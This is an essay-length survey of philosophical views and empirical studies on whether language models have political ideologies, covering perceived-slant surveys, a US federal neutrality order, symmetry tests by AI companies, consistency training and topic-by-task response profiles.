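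Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the vocabulary applies too widely, since even ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' statements back into questions, would have quasi-desires. Dennett's test of usefulness partly answers this, because we can predict ELIZA's output better from its few rules than from imagined desires.

### Legislators known only by their votes

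Aldahoul and colleagues define a model's ideology behaviourally, as a stable pattern of expressed positions, and defend this definition by comparing models with legislators and judges. A senator may support a farm subsidy because she thinks it is right, because her party told her to or because she needs farmers' votes. Her ideal point, the ideological position estimated from her voting record, is the same in each case. If votes are enough to establish a senator's ideology, it seems inconsistent to require proof that a model has inner convictions.

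Political scientists who scale a senator's votes assume that a single position lies behind them. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that this assumption does not hold for a model, which they describe as having a family of response patterns that vary with its role, instructions and settings. Repeated answers to the same prompt agreed almost perfectly when the randomness was set to zero, but this is stability only within a single pattern.

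A dispositional realist can accept all this. Sugar dissolves in water but not in oil, and its solubility is still a property of sugar. Similarly, a tendency to answer like a strong Democrat in a voter survey and like a moderate on bills in Congress can be a property of a model. But the realist then has to treat "GPT-4o is liberal" as short for a claim about how the model answers in particular circumstances, which an auditor chose.

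### The case for dropping the word

The most radical argument for eliminativism is that language models' outputs have no literal meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. If so, GPT-5.5 states no position when it produces the sentence "taxes on the wealthy should rise", and such sentences can't make up an ideology.

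One objection is that a model could borrow its meanings from other speakers, as people do when they talk about elms without being able to tell an elm from a beech, relying on experts who can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this reply. Even if they are right, readers will still understand the sentence as English and may change their minds about taxes, so we would need a way to describe the politics of the text as people read it.

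A more modest eliminativist thinks only that the word "ideology" misleads. People who hear that a chat model has a liberal ideology may expect it to defend liberal politicians in a scandal or resist conservative users, and the evidence doesn't support either expectation. "Measured lean" invites fewer such inferences, but a neutral term can hide a real difference. One model might lean left on a single quiz, while another leans left on several quizzes, when giving advice and when marking essays. We would want a stronger word for the second model.

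More audits alone won't settle this dispute, because someone who thinks an ideology requires felt commitment can accept every audit result and still refuse to say that a model has one. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disagreements about what models can do to much older disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

### A lookup table, an actor and two publics

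The three views give different verdicts on the following cases.

| Case | Realist | Attribution view | Eliminativist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table that stores a party's answers | The table has no ideology | The party's label fits the quiz and predicts nothing else | Only the party has an ideology |
| An actor who answers in character | His own views are what count | The label fits the character during the performance | People can have ideologies, but a model playing a part can't |
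| A model that one public calls left-wing and another calls centrist | One public is wrong, or they use different reference points | Both may be right | Report the answers and ratings without the label |

The German voting guide Wahl-O-Mat stores each party's answers to a few dozen statements. A program that printed the Greens' stored answers would receive the same score as the party. If we changed its answer on coal, its other answers would stay the same, and if we asked about a new issue, it would have nothing to print. Calling the program Green doesn't make its answers easier to predict, because we can already read them in the list.

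In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a table that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would behave like an intelligent person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. If all its political replies were Green, it would have a Green ideology under a purely behavioural definition, but a representational realist would not attribute one to it.

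No one could build a table that stored a reply to every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 pieces, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A language model can't have memorised a reply to each of them, so it must produce most replies from something more general. Its politics therefore can't be dismissed as mere lookup, but this doesn't establish that the general structure includes political commitments of the model's own.

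The actor example is harder to apply to models. Suppose the actor answers a survey in character as a supporter of Margaret Thatcher, and a pollster who doesn't know he is acting records him as a conservative. We can discover the pollster's mistake by finding out how the actor votes. When a chat model stops playing a role, we find the assistant persona, which training also produced. A realist might treat the assistant as the real speaker because it is the one most people meet. But that reason depends on how people use the model, which sounds more like the attribution view.

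It matters how the two publics disagree. They may differ only in where they put the centre. Edinburgh is in the north for a Londoner and in the south for a Shetlander, but its latitude is the same for both. They may also differ in which issues they weight most heavily. Suppose model A is left-wing on economics (−1) and conservative on culture (+1), while model B is mildly the opposite (+0.5 and −0.5). A public that gives more weight to economics will place A to the left of B, and one that gives more weight to culture will place A to the right of B.

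| How the public weighs the issues | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Economics 80%, culture 20% | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| Economics 20%, culture 80% | +0.6 | −0.3 |

The first public calls A the left-wing model and the second calls B the left-wing model, though neither has misread an answer. Realists are right that the models' positions on economics and culture are facts about their answers, but no further fact determines which model is more left-wing overall.

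### When readers are the measure

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used observers' judgements to measure the slant of AI models. They showed Americans unlabelled answers from 24 models made by eight companies and asked them to compare the answers' slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgements, about 18 each.

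Harrison reports that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. Averaged over all respondents, the perceived slant of Google's and DeepSeek's models was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Republicans and Democrats both saw the second-largest slant in xAI's models.

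In a later run on five models released by late summer 2025, Republicans again saw more left-wing slant in each model than Democrats did, and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in only three. The same answers from the other two models therefore looked left-wing to Republicans but not to Democrats. Hall concludes in *AI's Political Architecture* that bias on contested questions depends on who is judging and that there is no objectively correct answer to measure it against.

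His data also give the realist view some support. Supporters of opposing parties agreed on the direction of slant for most companies and put xAI in the same place, which we wouldn't expect if slant were only a matter of readers' perceptions. The two groups seem to differ more in where they place the centre than in the scale they use. But all the readers were American. Every country in the European Union has abolished the death penalty, so an argument for abolition that looks left-leaning in Ohio might look mainstream in Denmark.

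Readers can also detect a deliberate slant. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), most participants correctly recognised whether researchers had designed a fact-checking bot to be left-wing or right-wing. When people chose a bot, 88.8 percent of liberals took the left-wing one and 64.2 percent of conservatives took the right-wing one. A slant that comes from omission could be harder to see, though. A reply on school vouchers that leaves out the best argument for them may look balanced to a reader who has never heard that argument.

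Harrison reports that instructing models to be neutral lowered the slant that readers saw and made words such as "complex" and "balance" more common in the answers. If perceived slant is what matters, the instruction reduced the problem. A realist would still want to know whether the models had stopped favouring one side or had only started to write more carefully. Researchers could check by giving the same models a decision to make, such as which of two policies a council should fund.

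Choosing the observers is another problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have published assessments in which their own models graded the political slant of answers. In Hall's research, such grades often differed from the judgements of Americans. He objects to the companies grading their own models, but using the American public as the judge is also a choice, and would be an odd one for a model sold mainly in India.

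Describing a model as biased can change how people respond to it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which some Americans read a warning before using a model. One version said that such models often learn from left-leaning sources and favour progressive views, and the other said the reverse. The perception of bias made the model less persuasive. The two warnings can't both be right about the same model's overall lean, so the effect depends at least partly on what people have heard about the model.

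### Neutrality in a government contract

The dispute has practical consequences when a government wants to buy a neutral model. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

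The order treats neutrality as a property of a product, like a car's weight. A realist could accept this if the government specified which dispositions it meant and how to test for them. *AI's Political Architecture* criticized the administration for not explaining how to define or measure ideological bias.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions. Agencies must also give users a way to report outputs that breach the principles. The guidance sets no minimum score for models. An agency would judge neutrality partly from the vendor's account of the model's design and partly from user complaints, so the judgment would depend on observers even though the order refers only to the product.

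On the attribution view, a contract for a neutral model is incomplete unless it specifies whose judgment of neutrality applies. The order partly does this by labeling diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma. A model that advises a manager to interview a more diverse group of candidates might therefore count as slanted, while a different administration might call the same advice good personnel practice. The vendor could fall out of compliance without changing the model.

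An eliminativist would write the contract without the word "neutral". The contract could require a model to present the main arguments on a list of disputed policies, and to refuse requests about one party no more often than matching requests about the other. An agency could test these requirements without deciding what the model believes. Somebody would still have to make the political choice of which policies to list.

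### Political effects without a political mind

Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that technical objects can favour some groups over others. His best-known example is a set of low bridges on Long Island, which he said Robert Moses had designed to block buses and so keep out the poor and Black passengers who relied on them. Historians have since disputed the story. If it is true, the bridges served Moses's political aims without having any beliefs.

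Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is closer to most chat models. The machine, which University of California researchers began developing in the late 1940s, made harvesting cheaper for farms large enough to afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and thousands of farm workers lost their jobs. The research kept producing machines that suited the people who already had the most land and money, though Winner did not think anybody had plotted the outcome.

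A chat model could have political effects in the same way. Suppose a ministry uses one to summarise 50,000 public comments on a housing bill, and the model gives tenants' arguments slightly more space than landlords' because raters had preferred sympathetic replies. The minister would get a slanted picture of public opinion, whether or not the model has an ideology in any of the senses above. Winner's argument doesn't establish that such effects occur, and in the persuasion experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, models not instructed to persuade had no detectable effect on opinions. To find out whether the summaries were slanted, the ministry would have to compare them with the comments.

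The executive order's rule for developers covers only judgements that they encode intentionally, so the order fits the example of the bridges better than that of the harvester. An unplanned lean would fall outside that rule, though it might still breach the requirement that models be neutral. The order also leaves open how to treat a company that finds an unplanned lean in an audit and sells the model anyway.

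## Ways to describe a model's politics without human scales

A left-right score places a model on a scale that researchers built from people's answers, and it combines results across topics, users and tasks into one number. Some researchers have instead built a scale from models' own answers, or compared how a model treats opposing requests. Others report a table of results rather than a single score. All of these methods still rely at least partly on human judgements about what counts as a political difference.

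### Scales built from models' own answers

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, looked for the main political differences among 19 models without deciding beforehand what those differences would be. The study first appeared in 2024 and covers models of that period from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. The procedure had five steps:

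1. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, with prompts as plain as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". They did this in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages the model supported.
2. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description, presented as something "someone" had written, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".
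3. GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and tagged the person with political positions. Snowden's tags included support for freedom and human rights.
4. For every combination of model and language, the researchers averaged the ratings of all the people with a given tag. With 61 tags, this gave each of the 77 combinations a list of 61 numbers.
5. A statistical procedure, principal component analysis, found the dimensions along which these lists differed most.

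The main dimension accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation. Buyl and colleagues describe it as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second dimension accounted for 11.3 percent and ran from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order.

Something like left and right appears, but it looks more like the cultural half of the Western scale than the whole of it. Western models were relatively favourable to people tagged with equality and minority groups, but relatively critical of people tagged with Marxism and nationalisation, whom Russian models favoured. Many people in the second group were presumably Soviet or other communist leaders, and a warm description of them may have more to do with Russia than with public ownership. Anyone who read the main dimension as the usual left and right might reverse the models' economic positions.

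The method also depends on human categories. Its tags come from the Manifesto Project, whose researchers developed them to code party programmes. The analysis could show which tags go together, but not differences that no tag covers. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody systematically checked GPT-4's tagging. One person can have several tags, so the averages for "equality" and "minority groups" partly reflect ratings of the same people. This overlap makes the averages rise and fall together and probably inflates the 54.7 percent.

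The language of the prompt strongly affected where models fell. Models prompted in English, French or Spanish were generally nearer the progressive end, and those prompted in Arabic, Chinese or Russian nearer the nationalist end. American models prompted in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models prompted in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions.

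These results only partly support the title's claim about creators. The researchers recorded where each company was based, not what its staff believed, and did not try to identify causes. Region is also hard to separate from language. YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so Russian text may make up an unusually large share of its training data.

Comparisons within one country are more useful because they hold the language constant. Among American models prompted in English, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people with progressive tags, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Many people would have guessed this from the companies' reputations, but they might not have expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to resemble Grok, as they did. In the later study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall,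 readers saw far more left-wing slant in OpenAI's models than in Google's. The studies tested different versions of the models, but both results could be right, since a model can describe progressive politicians favourably and still give both sides of a policy question.

Each model's position on this map is relative to the other models. If all 19 models moved equally far to the left, the map would look the same, and if the researchers had added ten Chinese models, its centre would have shifted. The map includes no voters, so the problem of measurement invariance doesn't arise, but it also can't show whether a model is to the left of the public.

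The analysis also leaves out replies that could be politically revealing. When the researchers asked about Hunter Biden in Russian, YandexGPT referred them to a web search. They discarded this reply, other refusals, and descriptions that didn't match Wikipedia, which together made up about 14 percent of the total. If a company had trained its model to avoid certain politicians, the map would show little sign of it.

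### Matched requests from opposite sides

Symmetry tests check whether a model treats requests from opposing political sides alike. If a model writes an essay for one side but refuses to write one for the other, a tester can count that as a difference in treatment without placing the model on a political scale.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. On the Mexican border, the charged liberal version asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. The charged conservative version claims that the country is being invaded and asks why it doesn't use the military. A version of GPT-5 then graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased,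 by looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for one side
- refusing without a good reason

OpenAI reports little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. The worst scores for the two older models it tested, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. The models rarely refused without justification. Their usual faults were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and amplification.

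The overall score has no direction, so a model that always favoured the left and one that always favoured the right could receive the same number. OpenAI shows a direction only by comparing scores across types of question. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. But the questions also differ in subject. One border question is about dying children and the other about deploying soldiers, and this difference might affect the answers as much as the politics does.

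OpenAI also wrote reference answers that followed its own standard of objectivity and used them to refine the grading. The score therefore measures how far an answer is from the company's idea of a good one, and even the reference answers didn't score zero.

OpenAI applied the same grading to real traffic and estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The company points out that the figure is low partly because few conversations are about politics. If one response in 500 were political, for example, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 5 percent of the political ones.

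Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of more closely matched requests. Both requests in a pair are of the same kind and on the same topic, such as a persuasive essay for each side. The pairs cover 150 topics and include requests for stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the two replies in each pair and judged whether they were equally helpful and thorough. A pair would get a low score if one side received three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points. The grader also recorded whether replies acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

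In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94 percent, GPT-5 89 percent and Llama 4 66 percent. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9 percent. But Anthropic gave Claude a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt, and it says that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

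To check the grading, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85 percent of the time. High agreement shows that the two models apply the instructions alike, but the public could still disagree with both, and Hall's comparison of such grades with Americans' judgements suggests that it often would.

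A model can score high on even-handedness and still lean to one side. It might write equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request, yet argue against it whenever nobody specifies a side. In the Washington Post's test, a later Claude model often gave only the left-leaning position and never only the right-leaning one. Anthropic's prompt pairs include some requests for the model's opinion, but most specify which side the reply should take.

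### Training a model to be consistent

Symmetry tests can also provide a target for training. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired subjects such as socialism and capitalism, Obama and Reagan, and gun control and Second Amendment rights, and prompted models to argue for and against each. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering criticism of particular laws and movements instead.

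Phan and colleagues used two measures. For sentiment consistency, a judge model compared the two replies using a list of 38 rhetorical techniques, such as adding caveats for one side only. For helpfulness consistency, a judge rated how helpful each reply was. The researchers require both because a model could do well on the first by hedging about everything, or on the second by arguing passionately for whatever the user wanted.

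They then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on roughly 500 prompts for each measure. On the prompts for sentiment, the reward was a product:

reward = balance × helpfulness

An evasive answer that earns a perfect 1 for balance but only 0.1 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the replies during training, and GPT-5.5 judged them in the final test.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
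|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The trained model outscored every leading model in the study, which is not very surprising because training rewarded it for avoiding the same techniques that the test counts. A task in which models choose between outcomes for different groups of people provides better evidence. Qwen's choices initially implied that it valued the lives of several racial groups unequally, and the implied values were closer together after training. However, this task uses the method of Mazeika and colleagues, and Khan and colleagues found that a similar inequality vanished when GPT-4o could choose "no preference".

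The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading because the judge scores each reply separately and the researchers average the scores. A model that helps one side fully and the other not at all would score 50 percent, the same as a model that half-helps both. Only a score near 100 percent, like the trained model's, guarantees that both sides got similar help.

The figures for sentiment are far below the even-handedness scores that Anthropic reported. Both the models and the standards differ. Anthropic warned that fewer models would pass as the number of things compared increased, and 38 techniques is a large number to compare. Phan and colleagues call the asymmetries "manipulation", which is a stronger claim than their scores support, because the scores describe the text and not its effect on readers.

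### Two sides by assumption

To test a model for symmetry, researchers must first decide which subjects count as opposites. Phan and colleagues treat Islam as a left-coded subject and Christianity as a right-coded one. This makes some sense in the United States, where the left more often defends Muslims against hostility. In Egypt, a critic of Islam's role in politics is more likely to be a secular liberal than a conservative. There, the same pair of replies about Islam and Christianity would favour the other side, or neither.

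Pairs also fit a two-party system better than a parliament with many parties, like the Dutch one. A model could treat the Dutch Greens and the PVV identically and still ignore the Christian Democrats. OpenAI drew topics from American party platforms, and Anthropic says it concentrated on current American politics.

Even a well-chosen pair may not deserve equal treatment. Suppose a tester pairs a senator from each party, and one has been convicted of bribery. An accurate profile of that senator will be harsher, and a model that has learned to keep the tone equal will either understate the crime or describe the other senator too harshly. Phan and colleagues define bias as inconsistency, so that somebody who dislikes all animals equally has no bias against cats. But consistency can mean treating both sides the same or applying the same standard to both, and when the facts differ, applying the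 same standard leads to different treatment.

Consistency training even brings back the left-right scale. For each topic in the sentiment training, the researchers told a language model to write one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. The judge placed the trained model's replies between them on a scale from 1 to 5. The reward was highest at 3, so the model learned to aim for the midpoint.

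### A table instead of a point

A response profile is a table of a model's answers by topic, task and asker, which keeps separate the results that a single score combines. Ilias Chalkidis published the material for one in *Templated or fully synthetic?* in August 2026. He tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini on immigration, climate change, the adoption of AI and three wars. The prompts requested information, an opinion or a piece of writing, in wording that was neutral or favoured either side. Each topic had 50 prompts for each of the nine combinations of task and wording. Three other language models placed every reply on a scale from −2 to 2.

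The table shows the results for climate change. Negative numbers mean the replies leaned towards treating it as urgent. The last column is the simple average of the other three.

| Task | Neutral asker | Asker who wants urgent action | Asker who doubts the urgency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | −0.39 | −0.78 | −0.02 | −0.40 |
| Opinion | −0.30 | −1.04 | −0.14 | −0.49 |
| Writing | −0.06 | −1.98 | 1.00 | −0.35 |

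The rows show a different pattern for each kind of task, although the averages suggest a mild and steady lean. When people wanted information, the replies moved about equally far towards askers who wanted urgent action and towards doubters. When people wanted an opinion, the replies moved 0.74 points towards those who wanted urgent action but only 0.16 points towards doubters. In writing tasks, the model wrote for both sides, but its texts for urgent action were almost as one-sided as the scale allows, while its texts against it went only halfway to the limit on their side. Deference to climate scientists could explain that last difference, so it isn't necessarily a political preference.

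The pattern differed on other topics. On immigration, the opinions leaned 0.92 points towards expansion when the asker favoured it, but stayed close to neutral when the asker wanted restrictions. On the adoption of AI, the model accommodated both enthusiasts and sceptics. On Ukraine, the information and opinions it gave moved clearly towards pro-Ukrainian askers and not at all towards pro-Russian ones, but in writing tasks it sided with both. In the asker-identity experiment, by contrast, models moved furthest for self-declared conservatives. Chalkidis's prompts mostly conveyed the asker's side through slanted wording, which may affect a model less than an explicit label does.

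### How the prompts change the profile

Chalkidis mainly wanted to compare two ways of writing the prompts. Many studies use templates with a slot for the topic, such as "What is your opinion on X?" He compared these with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to imitate real ones from chat logs. Three human annotators saw a real, a templated and an imitated prompt side by side. They found the imitations about as natural as the real prompts and the templates clearly less natural.

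With templates, the average lean on climate change more than doubled, from −0.41 to −0.99. Two-thirds of the increase came from neutral askers. On neutral requests for information alone, the lean was −1.63 with templates and −0.39 with imitations. Chalkidis attributes this to the phrase that fills the templates' slot, "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which has to fit into 50 different sentences and implies that a response is needed. "The Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" had a similar effect.

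Across all 18 neutral combinations of topic and task, templated results were 0.48 points from the middle on average, compared with 0.07 for the imitations. An auditor who used templates would conclude that GPT 5.4 mini takes sides on climate change even with neutral users, while one who used imitations would find it close to balanced. Chalkidis found similar problems with templates when he tested Grok 4.3, though two models are too few to say how large the distortion usually is. The imitations could also be flawed, because a single model wrote all of them.

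A profile still contains assumptions. Chalkidis chose the two ends of each debate, and a person who wants rapid climate action through nuclear power and free markets might fit neither. A zero in a cell is as ambiguous as a centrist score, because it can come from balanced replies or from left-leaning and right-leaning replies that cancel out. Auditors could solve this by reporting the share of left-leaning, balanced and right-leaning replies in each cell, as the Washington Post did for its whole test.

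One drawback of a profile is that it doesn't yield a ranking. Six topics, three tasks and three kinds of asker give 54 numbers per model, and adding topics or languages would increase that number. Users can narrow the table to the cells that matter to them. A school that wants background reading on climate change would look mainly at the −0.39 for neutral requests for information. A debating club would care more about the writing row, which shows that one team would get a much more committed speech than the other.
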